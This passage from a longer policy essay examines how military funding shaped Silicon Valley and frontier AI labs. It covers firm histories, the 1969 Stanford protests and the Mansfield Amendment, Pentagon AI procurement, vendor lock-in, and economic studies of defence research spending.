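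Heinrich blames Varian's troubles on ill-conceived acquisitions that distracted it from research and specialised products. Semiconductors were also replacing microwave tubes in low-power civilian equipment, which weakened demand in the market Varian needed. Fairchild sold semiconductors, so comparing the two companies is an imperfect test of how dependence on the military affects a firm. Varian nevertheless became a $1 billion company with more than ten thousand employees by the mid-1980s, although industry analysts thought it was badly managed and called its earnings a "never-ending horror story".

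### Why defence firms converted badly

Other companies had similar trouble. General Electric, Zenith and several other outside firms opened microwave divisions in the valley in the 1950s, and most of these did not survive the 1960s. Heinrich attributes this partly to military specifications, which often demanded more than any civilian customer needed. Engineers who spent their careers meeting them tended to lose sight of cost. A computer built to military specifications in a small production run could cost ten times as much as a comparable civilian one without performing much better.

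The Pentagon's pricing rules made this worse by letting contractors renegotiate contracts years after signing them. Contractors therefore had less reason to control their spending than a company that had to sell at its list price. Secrecy was another obstacle. About half of Lockheed's revenue came from programmes that the government did not officially acknowledge, and the Pentagon often stopped companies from selling sensitive technology commercially.

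Many defence firms also had little idea how to sell to anyone else. Electronic Systems Laboratories, a Sunnyvale company that made battlefield electronics and software, moved into traffic management in the 1990s. It hoped to win a $150 million contract for an automated highway system but lost to a group led by General Motors. A government department ran that programme, so the company was still seeking government work.

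Yet military standards could help a company whose product had civilian uses. A contract from Autonetics, which built the Minuteman missile's guidance system, required Fairchild to document its manufacturing processes and set up high-reliability production lines. A transistor reliable enough for a missile was also useful in a commercial computer, whereas Varian's warship amplifiers had no civilian market.

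### The reply to Mazzucato

Alberto Mingardi, a historian of political thought, and Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, make a related argument against Mariana Mazzucato's case for the entrepreneurial state. Mingardi accepts that military technology has benefited civilians, but he complained to the IMF's magazine that Mazzucato presents these spillovers as the result of deliberate direction (IMF 2020).

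Mingardi (2015) argues in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* that anyone defending a government that picks winners has to show that it meant to pick them. He doubts that the defence agencies funding early computer networks had anything like the commercial internet in mind. He also points out that government spending in Western democracies grew from about 10 per cent of national income to more than 40 per cent during the twentieth century. With spending that high, some of the money was likely to go to work connected to a successful invention.

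McCloskey and Mingardi (2020) extend the argument in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State*, attributing modern prosperity to human ingenuity freed from coercion. In an article for AIER, a free-market research institute, they give the example of satellite navigation, which the military developed to locate forces on a battlefield and private companies had to adapt heavily before it was useful in a smartphone. They object to crediting the state with a product just because public money appears somewhere in its supply chain. Boudreaux, an economist, adds that government programmes lack the feedback of profit and loss, so they can succeed as engineering and fail as business. Lockheed's satellites, which were too expensive for commercial buyers, fit that description.

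Mingardi's point about intention is a strong objection to the idea that governments can plan commercial breakthroughs. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that military spending mattered, because spending can have benefits that nobody intended. The chip also fits his argument poorly, because the military wanted much smaller electronics and paid people to work on them, even if some of that money went to the wrong method and nobody in the Air Force was thinking about office computers.

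### Whether the civilian market needed the military one

The main reply to this view is that Fairchild could leave the military market only because it had started there. Its first customers paid prices few civilian buyers would have considered, and Noyce himself said high military prices helped to subsidise the commercial products. Similarly, the Computer History Museum says Apollo's decision to rely on chips for its guidance computer, which critics at the time called reckless, helped to establish the technology.

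Civilian demand might have developed in another way. By 1959 Japanese companies were making more transistors a year than American companies. About 55 per cent of the Japanese transistors went into radios, most of them for export, according to Flamm, who criticises Lécuyer for leaving foreign competitors out of his book. So a transistor industry could grow on consumer sales. But radios could use lower-quality transistors. Japan's success doesn't show that radio makers would have paid for early silicon devices, or for chips at a time when most failed in the factory.

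Noyce was confident that somebody else would soon have invented the chip if Fairchild had not. He may have been right, but that leaves open who would have bought it. Mingardi quotes the historian Price Fishback, who judges that military support was enough to develop the internet's early technology but was arguably not necessary. Much the same could be said of the chip. Military orders probably made cheap civilian chips available some years earlier, which is a large effect in a young industry but a smaller one than creating the market.

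### One customer among many

On this view, AI labs should sell to the government as one customer among many. A lab following Fairchild's example would fund its research from commercial revenue, choose its own research problems and sell products to the military that civilians also buy. It would also keep military sales to a small enough share of its total that it could survive losing them. Varian, which made 65 per cent of its sales to the military, could not absorb a temporary cut in orders without making a loss.

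The frontier labs had civilian products before their military awards, so they already look more like Fairchild in the late 1960s than Fairchild in 1958. But they may not be as free as Fairchild was to refuse the military. Fairchild could pass up the Minuteman II contract and lose only the sale, whereas Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use led to an ultimatum.

In *The Pentagon Is Eating Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that defence money is drawing some technology companies away from consumers and back to government contracts. He bases this on *Valley of Death*, a book by Sharon Weinberger, a journalist who has covered the weapons industry for more than two decades. Weinberger describes entrepreneurs who plan their businesses around winning government contracts, and investors who call their money "patriotic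 capital". The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told her that every drone company he had five years ago wanted to make deliveries for Walmart, and that they now get 90 per cent of their revenue from the military. Palmer Luckey, who made virtual reality headsets for gamers before founding the weapons company Anduril, predicts that every soldier will have an augmented reality headset before every consumer does.

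Williams and Luckey both have money in defence technology, and neither remark shows that consumers have lost a product they would have bought. Drone delivery may have been a disappointing business anyway. Petti's argument is a reasonable warning about drone makers, since a company that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from the military is more exposed than Varian was in 1963. It is less convincing for the frontier labs. Petti himself cites an official who told CNN that the AI tools at US Special Operations Command are mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick".

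## The view that military ties distort technology and weaken public control

Critics of Silicon Valley's military ties mostly accept that defence money mattered, but they make two complaints about what came with it, often in the same article. One is that the Pentagon steers research towards war, so scientists work on problems they would not otherwise have chosen. The other is that private suppliers have gained power over public decisions, such as how the military picks its targets.

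The complaint that military ties distort technology needs different evidence from the complaint that they weaken public control, and the two can conflict. The Pentagon can steer research only if it has a lot of power over the people it pays, but it has too little power over suppliers it can't do without.

### Classified research at Stanford

In 1966, after news of secret CIA contracts at other universities, Stanford admitted that its electronics laboratories had been running a CIA-sponsored study of communications and surveillance for eight years. The laboratories also had classified contracts with the armed services. Leslie writes that the engineers knew all about this work but that its extent shocked the rest of the university. Terman defended it by arguing that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to take on secret research. A faculty committee spent a year surveying the projects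 and found little evidence that secrecy had damaged academic values.

As the Vietnam War escalated, students turned their attention to SRI, the research institute that Stanford still owned. SRI's military contracts were worth $28.7 million in 1969, well above Stanford's own, and its work had included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand. On 9 April 1969 protesters occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days and used its print shop to publish exposés of the research done there. They wanted both institutions to end classified research and all work on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, classified or not.

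On 24 April the academic senate adopted guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus. A participants' website, A3M Reunion's *A3M E-Mail List*, credits the protest movement with this, and the timing supports the claim. The earlier faculty committee had led to little change, but during the 1969 crisis the dean of engineering announced that his school would stop taking classified contracts.

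SRI's future was harder to settle. Most members of a joint faculty and student committee wanted to sell the institute to itself, with binding promises not to do chemical weapons, counterinsurgency or other "morally offensive" research. Some members thought such promises too vague to enforce and wanted Stanford to get the best price. A radical minority wanted the university to keep SRI and change what it worked on. Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University* reproduces the protesters' guidelines, which also called for Stanford and SRI to become a centre of research for peaceful purposes.

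In May the trustees voted to make SRI independent without any restrictions. Under the terms they presented in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1 per cent of its gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. By then one of Stanford's military laboratories had closed, and 25 of its staff had moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. The protesters had stopped classified research at Stanford, but some of the people who had done it continued at SRI, which the university no longer controlled.

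None of this shows that military money had changed what Stanford's scientists studied. A group of graduate students began investigating that question in October 1969 and collected details of about a hundred Pentagon contracts at the university. They found that professors described their projects as fundamental science, while the Pentagon's contract monitors described the same projects as having narrower military applications. The Army's chief scientist told them that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder".

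### The Mansfield Amendment

In Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the U.S. Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, though The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) says Senator Fulbright of Arkansas introduced it. Mansfield said the Pentagon had spent $400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. According to Physics Today, the department replied that the figure covered all its relatively basic research, much of it relevant to current or future military needs.

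The Crimson predicted that the law probably would not end most Pentagon grants at Harvard, and nationally the immediate cuts were small. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the armed services reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. About half of those were due to receive a total of $8.8 million that year, roughly 2 per cent of the Pentagon's research funds. The eventual loss was probably larger, because many of the projects had been funded for years and their researchers would have expected more money.

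The Pentagon gave its reviewers no common guidance on what the law's wording meant, and the results were erratic. Only five of 200 general physics projects failed the Navy's first reviews, but 47 failed the final ones. The Navy also dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors didn't serve long enough for it to matter. ARPA disqualified nothing. It kept a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural science. GAO questioned this because the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, had a legal duty to support that kind of work.

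The House soon wanted to drop the restriction. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reports that the Pentagon was doing more than the law required and stopping some projects funded with earlier years' money. In negotiations over the next year's bill, House members complained that narrow readings of relevance were hurting basic research.

The law also affected how people described research. Project managers now had to state in writing how a project related to a military function before approving or continuing it. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* sees some truth in the allegation that the amendment caused military and academic descriptions to differ. The Stanford students were collecting their descriptions at about the time the services were writing these statements, so the law may have caused part of the gap they found. Its supporters hoped it would reduce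 military influence on universities, but it gave scientists who kept their Pentagon grants a new reason to present their work as military.

### What the Pentagon asks AI researchers for

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) provide the most detailed recent evidence on steering. They studied solicitations, the documents in which an agency invites academics to propose research. They started with 46,175 from the federal grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then narrowed these to the 7,187 in PDF form, which covered late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the documents, find programmes that the Pentagon reissued from year to year, and sort passages by theme. Then they read a selection closely, including three long-running basic research programmes and a set of DARPA documents that mentioned AI.

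They found that funding calls for "basic research" often included military conditions. A 2024 fellowship call defined basic research as study without specific applications in mind, then required it to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Many calls also followed a pattern the paper calls "one small problem", in which the agency praises a method, points out that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix this. In a 2021 call, for example, the agency praised the success at chess and Go of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

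The fellowship programme's goals changed most clearly in neuroscience. In 2016 it sought links between brains and machines partly to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries, but in later years it sought them to connect soldiers to AI systems.

Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because each side draws the other into its plans. Academics fit their proposals to military priorities, and the agencies take up whatever methods academics are excited about. New techniques appeared in the agencies' solicitations shortly after they became prominent in academic work. The Pentagon also followed researchers in the biggest shift in AI between 2017 and 2024. In 2017 and 2018, the agencies complained in their solicitations of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and several solicitations ruled out funding it. By 2024, AI featured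 even in the sections on materials science and applied mathematics.

The paper calls its analysis indicative rather than a survey of the whole collection, and says that studying the contracts actually awarded would deepen it. A solicitation is good evidence of what an agency hoped to fund, but the claim that it changed anyone's research is an inference. A professor can add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the work already planned, though this is harder where the money matters a great deal, as at Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon.

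The argument about steering applies less well to the frontier labs, which had set their direction before the Pentagon made its awards in 2025.

### Private suppliers and public decisions

The complaint about private power is more relevant to the labs. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the anthropologist Roberto González for Brown University's Costs of War project, gives figures for the money involved. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company won about $28 billion in awards between 2018 and 2022. The five largest contracts that military and intelligence agencies disclosed with technology companies from 2019 to 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into defence start-ups from 2021 to 2023, 40 per cent more than in the previous seven years combined.

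A contract's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it, and actual spending may be much lower. González says secrecy makes the true total hard to establish. His prediction that this investment will produce costly, ineffective and unsafe weapons goes well beyond what the spending figures can show. The figures also can't show who makes the decisions. The government refused Lockheed a licence to sell satellite images despite the company's huge sales.

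In *The War Over Defense Tech*, an essay in the New York Review of Books, the historian Glickman (2025) explains how a supplier might gain the upper hand. The essay starts with the 1980s, when government planning became politically unacceptable. Chip companies still got federal help, including tax incentives, relief from antitrust rules and diplomatic pressure on Japan to buy foreign chips, but they publicly credited their success to entrepreneurs. Glickman argues that newer defence companies such as Palantir and Anduril now call for a revival of American industry while backing politicians who are dismantling the public research and expertise that revival would need.

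Much of Glickman's case concerns vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving is too expensive. Palantir keeps its code private and hosts the software itself, so a customer who wants to leave has to replace the system and retrain everyone who uses it. Eric Robinson, a former Army officer, recalled that the company recoded his data so that he couldn't export it. Newer Pentagon rules for buying "anything-as-a-service" let companies change their products or shut them off, which Glickman says gives the companies a veto over how the military uses those products.

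Her best example of lost public capacity involves truck repair rather than software. Justin McIntosh, a former Green Beret, had a damaged truck in a part of Syria where his unit had come under fire. The military had handed repairs to contractors, who didn't want to travel there and wanted him to drive the truck hundreds of kilometres to a safe base.

These stories show that lock-in happens and can be dangerous, but not how common it is. Glickman accepts that a company's power to switch off a service depends on its contract. She also reports that the Trump administration took a stake of roughly 10 per cent in Intel and demanded a share of what Nvidia makes from selling AI chips to China, so the government clearly has power over technology companies.

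*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) applies the argument directly to AI. During the Second World War, they write, government planners set prices and wages and decided who got scarce materials. From the end of the 1970s the government increasingly paid companies to develop its technology, and it lost much of its own ability to make weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. It expected competition to make everything cheaper and faster. But defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, the industry merged into a few dominant firms, and costs did not fall.

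Toh and Mullins's main example is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military has used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Its tools include language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Toh and Mullins argue that because the military mostly rents this technology, it has limited ability to inspect the models and data that inform its decisions about whom to attack. They also cite reports that the military has struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude from critical systems since blacklisting the company in February 2026.

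This is the critics' strongest evidence about private power, because it concerns a system that has a known owner and is used in decisions about killing people. It shows the military's dependence on private companies more clearly than it shows their control over the military. Toh and Mullins themselves say that the Pentagon won the immediate fight with Anthropic, since other AI companies then signed deals that appear to give the Pentagon more say over how it uses their models.

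Their history also needs some qualification, because private companies were building the military's most sensitive technology well before the 1970s, as Lockheed did in Sunnyvale. But in the 1950s the military tested Stanford's prototypes in its own laboratories, so it had people who could judge what it was buying. The loss of that expertise seems to explain today's dependence better than private ownership alone.

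### Refusing, legislating and rebuilding

The critics' remedies conflict with one another. Widder and colleagues say that academics with Pentagon funding must face their part in American military power. Refusing the money is one obvious response, although they don't demand it. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee AI, especially the data systems behind battlefield intelligence. It would still buy commercial products, but it would have to accept higher costs at first. To do this, the Pentagon would need to hire some of the people who might refuse to work for it. If it succeeded, it would also be better able to direct research towards war.

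A new law like the Mansfield Amendment would create a different problem. It would push research without a clear military use towards civilian agencies, which helps scientists only if Congress gives those agencies more money. In 1970 the NSF asked for a larger budget, partly to take over good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped. But if the Pentagon funds less open research, it may also have fewer ties to independent experts, and Toh and Mullins want it to have more expertise. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* more modestly calls for careful scrutiny and wide public debate before any move towards autonomous warfare. This could be combined with any of the other remedies, but it leaves open who would have the final say.

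A common objection to refusing military work is that somebody less careful will do it. When Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, Palantir soon took over the contract, much as SRI had taken over some of Stanford's. The work continued in both cases, but this doesn't show that the new supplier was less careful, which would require comparing how each did the job. Still, a supplier that refuses in the hope of stopping a project will probably be replaced. This applies to the four main frontier labs too, since the Pentagon can ask the other three if one refuses.

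Defenders of the Pentagon also argue that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country defends itself. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said after the dispute with Anthropic that the military's rules and policies can't be in the hands of "one private company". This is a good reason not to let a lab set military policy through its terms of service, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Toh and Mullins would agree with much of this argument, since they also want democratic control. But it is weak when applied to a professor who turns down a grant or a company that declines to sell, because neither is deciding what the military may do.

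It also leaves open which part of the government should decide. Section 203 was badly drafted, but both houses of Congress passed it, and Mansfield could ask public auditors to check how the Pentagon was applying it. Pentagon officials, by contrast, negotiate "any lawful use" clauses with suppliers.

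## How much growth did defence research spending cause?

Company histories can't show how much of Silicon Valley's growth the military caused, because nobody can observe how Santa Clara County would have developed without defence contracts. Watkins-Johnson might never have been founded, or Dean Watkins might have found other buyers for his tubes. The engineers and investors who went into defence firms might have built something else.

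It is also hard to tell whether defence spending made a place grow or went to one that was already growing. Lockheed moved its missile division to Sunnyvale mainly to draw on Stanford's engineers, and other companies had the same reason to come. *Government Support Actually Integral to Silicon Valley's Development*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a 1992 congressional study that ranked Santa Clara County first in the country for defence contract dollars per worker. The county could have ranked first because defence money built the region, or because the Pentagon went where the best electronics firms already were.

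Economists look for funding given for reasons unrelated to the recipient's prospects, such as a war, a Soviet satellite launch or a narrow margin in a grant competition, and compare the recipients with similar places or firms that got less. But their studies measure different outcomes. A region can produce more patents without producing more goods, and its output can grow at the expense of other regions without raising national productivity.

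### Patents and the wartime contracts

For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all 2,254 research contracts that OSRD signed during the Second World War. The contracts went to 461 firms and universities and cost more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. Before the war, the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture. At the wartime peak, it was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

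Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD research. Then they followed patenting from 1930 to 1970 with an equation that, in simplified form, is:

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

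The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places, such as Boston having more inventors than a farming county, and the year effect removes changes that happened everywhere, such as a national boom. The remaining term, βₜ, measures how much faster patenting had grown by year t in heavily funded clusters than in lightly funded ones. If OSRD had picked places where patenting was already growing faster, βₜ would have been rising before 1940.

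The gap in patenting between clusters with more OSRD research and those with less was flat before 1940. It jumped during the war, fell when the contracts ended and then rose for the next two decades. Clusters with double the OSRD rate, say 20 per cent instead of 10 per cent, had about 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD research.

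OSRD chose projects to help win the war and paid little attention to what civilians might buy afterwards, which makes it more plausible that its money caused this growth. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets looked like weapons for a later war. In a 2024 American Economic Association interview, *The roots of US innovation clusters*, Gross says that the places OSRD relied on were more inventive than others before the war, but that their lead was not growing.

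That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that research spending caused the growth. Two places could have grown at the same rate during the Depression and still diverged in the 1950s if one had a better university when electronics took off. Military factories might also have been in the same places as the research and caused some of the growth. Gross and Sampat tested whether wartime equipment orders explained their results and found that the orders probably did not.

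### Growth after the contracts ended

The growth did not depend on continued federal research money. In a 2022 draft with more detail on this point, Gross and Sampat controlled for the share of each cluster's later patents that the government had funded, and the estimated effect of wartime research hardly changed. The effect was also similar in clusters with high and low government funding after the war.

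Most of the growth came from outside the wartime contractors, and few of the additional patents cited OSRD inventions. Companies moved in from other counties, local firms entered new fields, and new firms started patenting. The share of patents held by each cluster's largest patent-holder fell. Economists call this agglomeration, in which firms benefit from being near others that employ similar specialists, use the same suppliers and exchange ideas. Saxenian describes Silicon Valley in much the same way.

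However, Gross and Sampat measured later government support by counting patents from government-funded research. A big order for missiles or radar tubes might produce few patents and still keep a region's factories busy. So their test is good evidence that clusters could grow without further research grants, but much weaker evidence that they could have grown without military customers.

The draft also reports that in 1980, electrical industries employed roughly 90 per cent more people in counties that had done related OSRD research than in counties that had not. There were no comparable employment figures from before the war, so some of that difference may predate OSRD.

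### Middlesex County in numbers

Middlesex County includes Cambridge, home to MIT and Harvard. OSRD put its main radar laboratory at MIT, and Terman's Radio Research Laboratory was at Harvard. The Boston area was not yet a centre of electronics. MIT had a few scientists who knew about microwaves, was close to an airport and the sea for testing, and had good connections to OSRD's leaders.

From 1941 to 1948, 446 of the county's patents, or 12.3 per cent, came from OSRD research. In communications, the category that includes radar, the wartime agency's research produced 216 patents. That was 45.5 per cent of the county's communications patents, which implies a total of about 475.

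Middlesex County's annual patents roughly doubled during the war, then fell back to about their pre-war level. They began rising again in the early 1950s and reached twice the pre-war level by the mid-1960s. Patenting in most other Massachusetts counties stayed fairly stable. If Middlesex would have followed the same path without OSRD, the war accounts for nearly all of the later doubling. In communications, annual patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level, though that level was very low.

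The fall after the war shows that the growth of the 1950s was not just the wartime projects continuing. But it leaves a gap of several years in which other things could have started the growth. The rise began at about the time of the Korean War, which brought new military contracts to universities. Data from one county can't separate these causes. The national comparison separates them better, and its result doesn't depend on Massachusetts, since Gross and Sampat get similar results when they leave out the states with the most OSRD patents.

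### What this means for Santa Clara County

Gross and Sampat include Santa Clara County, "to some degree", among the places that had OSRD research and grew after the war. But they think Silicon Valley's growth is "more attributable to postwar developments".

The contract totals in their draft support this. California received $97.3 million from OSRD, 21 per cent of the national total. The California Institute of Technology, near Los Angeles, received $76.6 million of that, and the University of California received $14.6 million. That left about $6 million, little more than 1 per cent of OSRD's spending, for every other contractor in the state, including Stanford and all the valley's companies.

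The draft also finds that the whole effect came from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. The future Silicon Valley had only some small electronics firms before the war, so it does not look like a typical beneficiary. Central New Jersey looks like a typical beneficiary and had far more OSRD research, but it did not become another Silicon Valley. Gross and Sampat leave open the question of why.

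A comparison between counties could still miss some of OSRD's effect on the valley. The patents from Terman's wartime laboratory count towards Massachusetts, but Terman took what he learned there back to Stanford, and that may have helped to create the valley's microwave industry.

The military money that mattered most to Silicon Valley came later and went to the Navy's tube research, the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and the spy satellites. Gross and Sampat's study makes it more plausible that military-funded research could start a cluster, but it does not measure the effect of these later programmes.

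### Private research

Public research money could also reduce private research. A company might use a contract to pay for work it would have done anyway, or the government might hire scientists whom companies wanted. Economists call this crowding out, and they use "crowding in" for the opposite effect, when public money leads companies to spend more of their own on research.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) looked for both effects in data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending, since military budgets usually rise and fall for strategic reasons.

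In the 2019 version of the paper, Moretti and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent more government-funded research leads to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect called crowding in. If an industry does $100 million of research with public money and $200 million with its own, an extra $10 million from the government would bring another $10 million to $12 million from the companies.

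The extra private research also raised productivity. Some of the benefit went abroad, because companies in the same industry in other countries increased their research too.

This finding is a serious problem for the view that military research mostly replaces research that companies would have done anyway. But it is an average across many industries and countries, so it is weak evidence about any particular firm. Fairchild, for instance, did a great deal of research with hardly any military research money.

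### Open and narrow awards

The effect of public money also depends on what the government asks for. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of award in the Air Force's part of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that funds research at small companies.

When the Air Force held competitions, it traditionally described exactly what it wanted. One competition was for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. Another, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was for a way to measure the "health" of certain electrically resistant materials. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need.

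In both kinds of competition, three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. Companies just above the cutoff are usually much like those just below it, so if the winners do much better afterwards, the award is probably the reason. Howell and colleagues focused on 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award, and followed them until early 2023.

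Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a military contract outside the SBIR programme by 11.4 percentage points (the average was about 16.5 per cent), its chance of getting venture capital by 12 points (average about 7 per cent) and its chance of getting a patent by 8.9 points (average about 11 per cent). Narrow awards had no positive effect on any of these. They made a company more likely to win another SBIR award, so the programme was partly supporting firms that specialised in winning its competitions.

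Open competitions may have succeeded partly because they attracted younger companies and more applicants from places like Silicon Valley. But the wording of the request seems to matter too. Howell and colleagues found that open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to narrow competitions. And winning a narrow competition did increase patenting when its topic was less specific.

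Their explanation is that the Air Force often doesn't know what companies could offer. Robert Noyce would probably have agreed, since he thought the Air Force was backing the wrong approach to miniature electronics. An open award lets a start-up adapt something it is already developing for civilians, and then show investors that a very large customer is interested.

Howell and colleagues mention the weapons company Anduril, whose first federal contract was an open Air Force award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. This example is weaker evidence than their statistics, because Anduril already had venture capital before the award and nobody knows what it would have won without the award.

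The results cover only a few years and measure success by contracts, investment and patents. Some of the venture capital that went to the winners might otherwise have gone to other start-ups, so the economy didn't necessarily gain when the winners did.

### Local output and the space race

The space race is the best test of how a huge technology programme affects local output, although NASA is a civilian agency. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, and its contractors employed 376,700 people at their peak in 1965. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimated the space race's effect on American manufacturing between 1947 and 1992.

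NASA had to move quickly, so it gave contracts to companies that already had useful technology. Those companies might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore identified space-related industries without relying on NASA's choice of contractors. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that spaceflight required, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in each county already specialised in them. They compared the growth of these local industries with that of others before and after the space race began.

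Employment, output and capital in the space industries grew by about 35 to 50 per cent, according to *Technological spillovers* (2025), the American Economic Association's interview with the two economists. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The contractors became larger without becoming much more productive. The effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s, so slow adoption of new technology does not explain why they were limited.

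Kantor and Whalley estimate that local output rose by about 30 cents for every dollar NASA spent. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. A figure below a dollar suggests that the contractors were partly using workers and factories that would otherwise have made something else. In their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley had estimated $1.60. In both versions, they found no sign that NASA's contractors made neighbouring firms more productive.

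These estimates may have missed benefits that were not local. They leave out NASA's own laboratories and its spending at universities, as well as other countries and everything outside manufacturing. Comparing counties also makes it hard to detect anything that helps all of them at once. For example, NASA's early orders for chips helped make chips cheaper, which eventually benefited companies across the country.

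### Why the war and the space race came out differently

Gross and Sampat found that the effects of wartime research spread well beyond the original contractors, while Kantor and Whalley found that those of NASA's spending did not. The findings differ partly because they measured different things, since a county can produce more patents without its factories becoming more productive. But Gross and Sampat also found more new firms and more jobs in related industries, so the results conflict to some extent.

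The amount of money doesn't explain the difference. OSRD's wartime contracts cost about $9 billion in total in today's money, while NASA's 1966 budget alone was about $51 billion in similar prices.

Kantor's explanation is that the moon programme mostly combined existing ideas and developed them faster. OSRD worked on much newer technologies, such as microwave radar. Ten universities held more than 60 per cent of OSRD's funding by value, whereas universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the people working for NASA and its contractors in 1965. People who learn a new technology in a university laboratory may find it easier to take it elsewhere than people who build one company's spacecraft. OSRD also started when there was almost no federal research money, but by 1961 the military had been paying for electronics for two decades.

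Any of these could be the main reason, and two programmes are too few to tell which. If Kantor is right, though, the valley's military contracts probably differed in their effects. Stanford's tube research was much like OSRD's work, and it led to new companies such as Huggins Laboratories and Watkins-Johnson. Lockheed's missile and satellite work was more like NASA's programme. It employed far more people but may have done less for other industries per dollar, despite exceptions such as the clean rooms that chipmakers later used.

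### National productivity

Local gains can't simply be added up to get a national gain, because some may come at the expense of other places, as when a company moves its research from Ohio to Massachusetts. Gross and Sampat accept that their comparison between clusters measures a widening gap, which could come partly from decline in the places that got less funding.

They therefore compared American patents with British and French ones. In their draft, American patenting in the fields with the most OSRD research was more than 40 per cent higher after the war than if it had followed the foreign pattern. This suggests that the war added to American invention in electronics and communications. But invention may have fallen slightly in fields where OSRD did little, so some of the increase may have been invention moving from those fields. The war also damaged Britain and France, which could distort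 the comparison if it hurt their electronics research more than their other research.

Studies of the whole economy disagree about how much public research is worth. Kantor and Whalley found that the space race had only modest effects on the industries involved, both nationally and locally. *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026) used American data from 1947 to 2018 and found that public research had strong and lasting effects on output. Mazzucato also argues for the entrepreneurial state. The result covers public research in general, so it can't show that military research was responsible. It also comes from a single country, where wars, taxes and trade were changing at the same time.

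*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, separates defence research from other public research. When the government reduced its deficits in recent decades, most of the cuts to research fell on defence, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that future cuts to civilian research could do more harm to productivity and growth. That implies civilian research is worth more to the economy, dollar for dollar. This need not contradict Moretti and colleagues, because defence research could still raise productivity, but by less than civilian research does. But it weakens the argument, based on Silicon Valley's history, for more military research as a way to make the country richer.

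### Companies that already have the money

None of these studies includes a company like today's frontier AI labs, which can raise tens of billions of dollars privately. OSRD paid for research when there was hardly any other federal money for it. The Air Force's open awards went to small companies and seem to have worked partly by helping them persuade investors, which OpenAI doesn't need because it can already show investors that it has customers.

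Moretti and colleagues' estimate gives absurd results when applied to a company of this size. If a lab had $200 million of government research money and $20 billion of its own, a 10 per cent increase in the government money would be $20 million. On their figures, that would lead the lab to spend an extra $1 billion or more. The estimate is an average across ordinary industries, so we can't use it to predict what happens when public money is about 1 per cent of the total.

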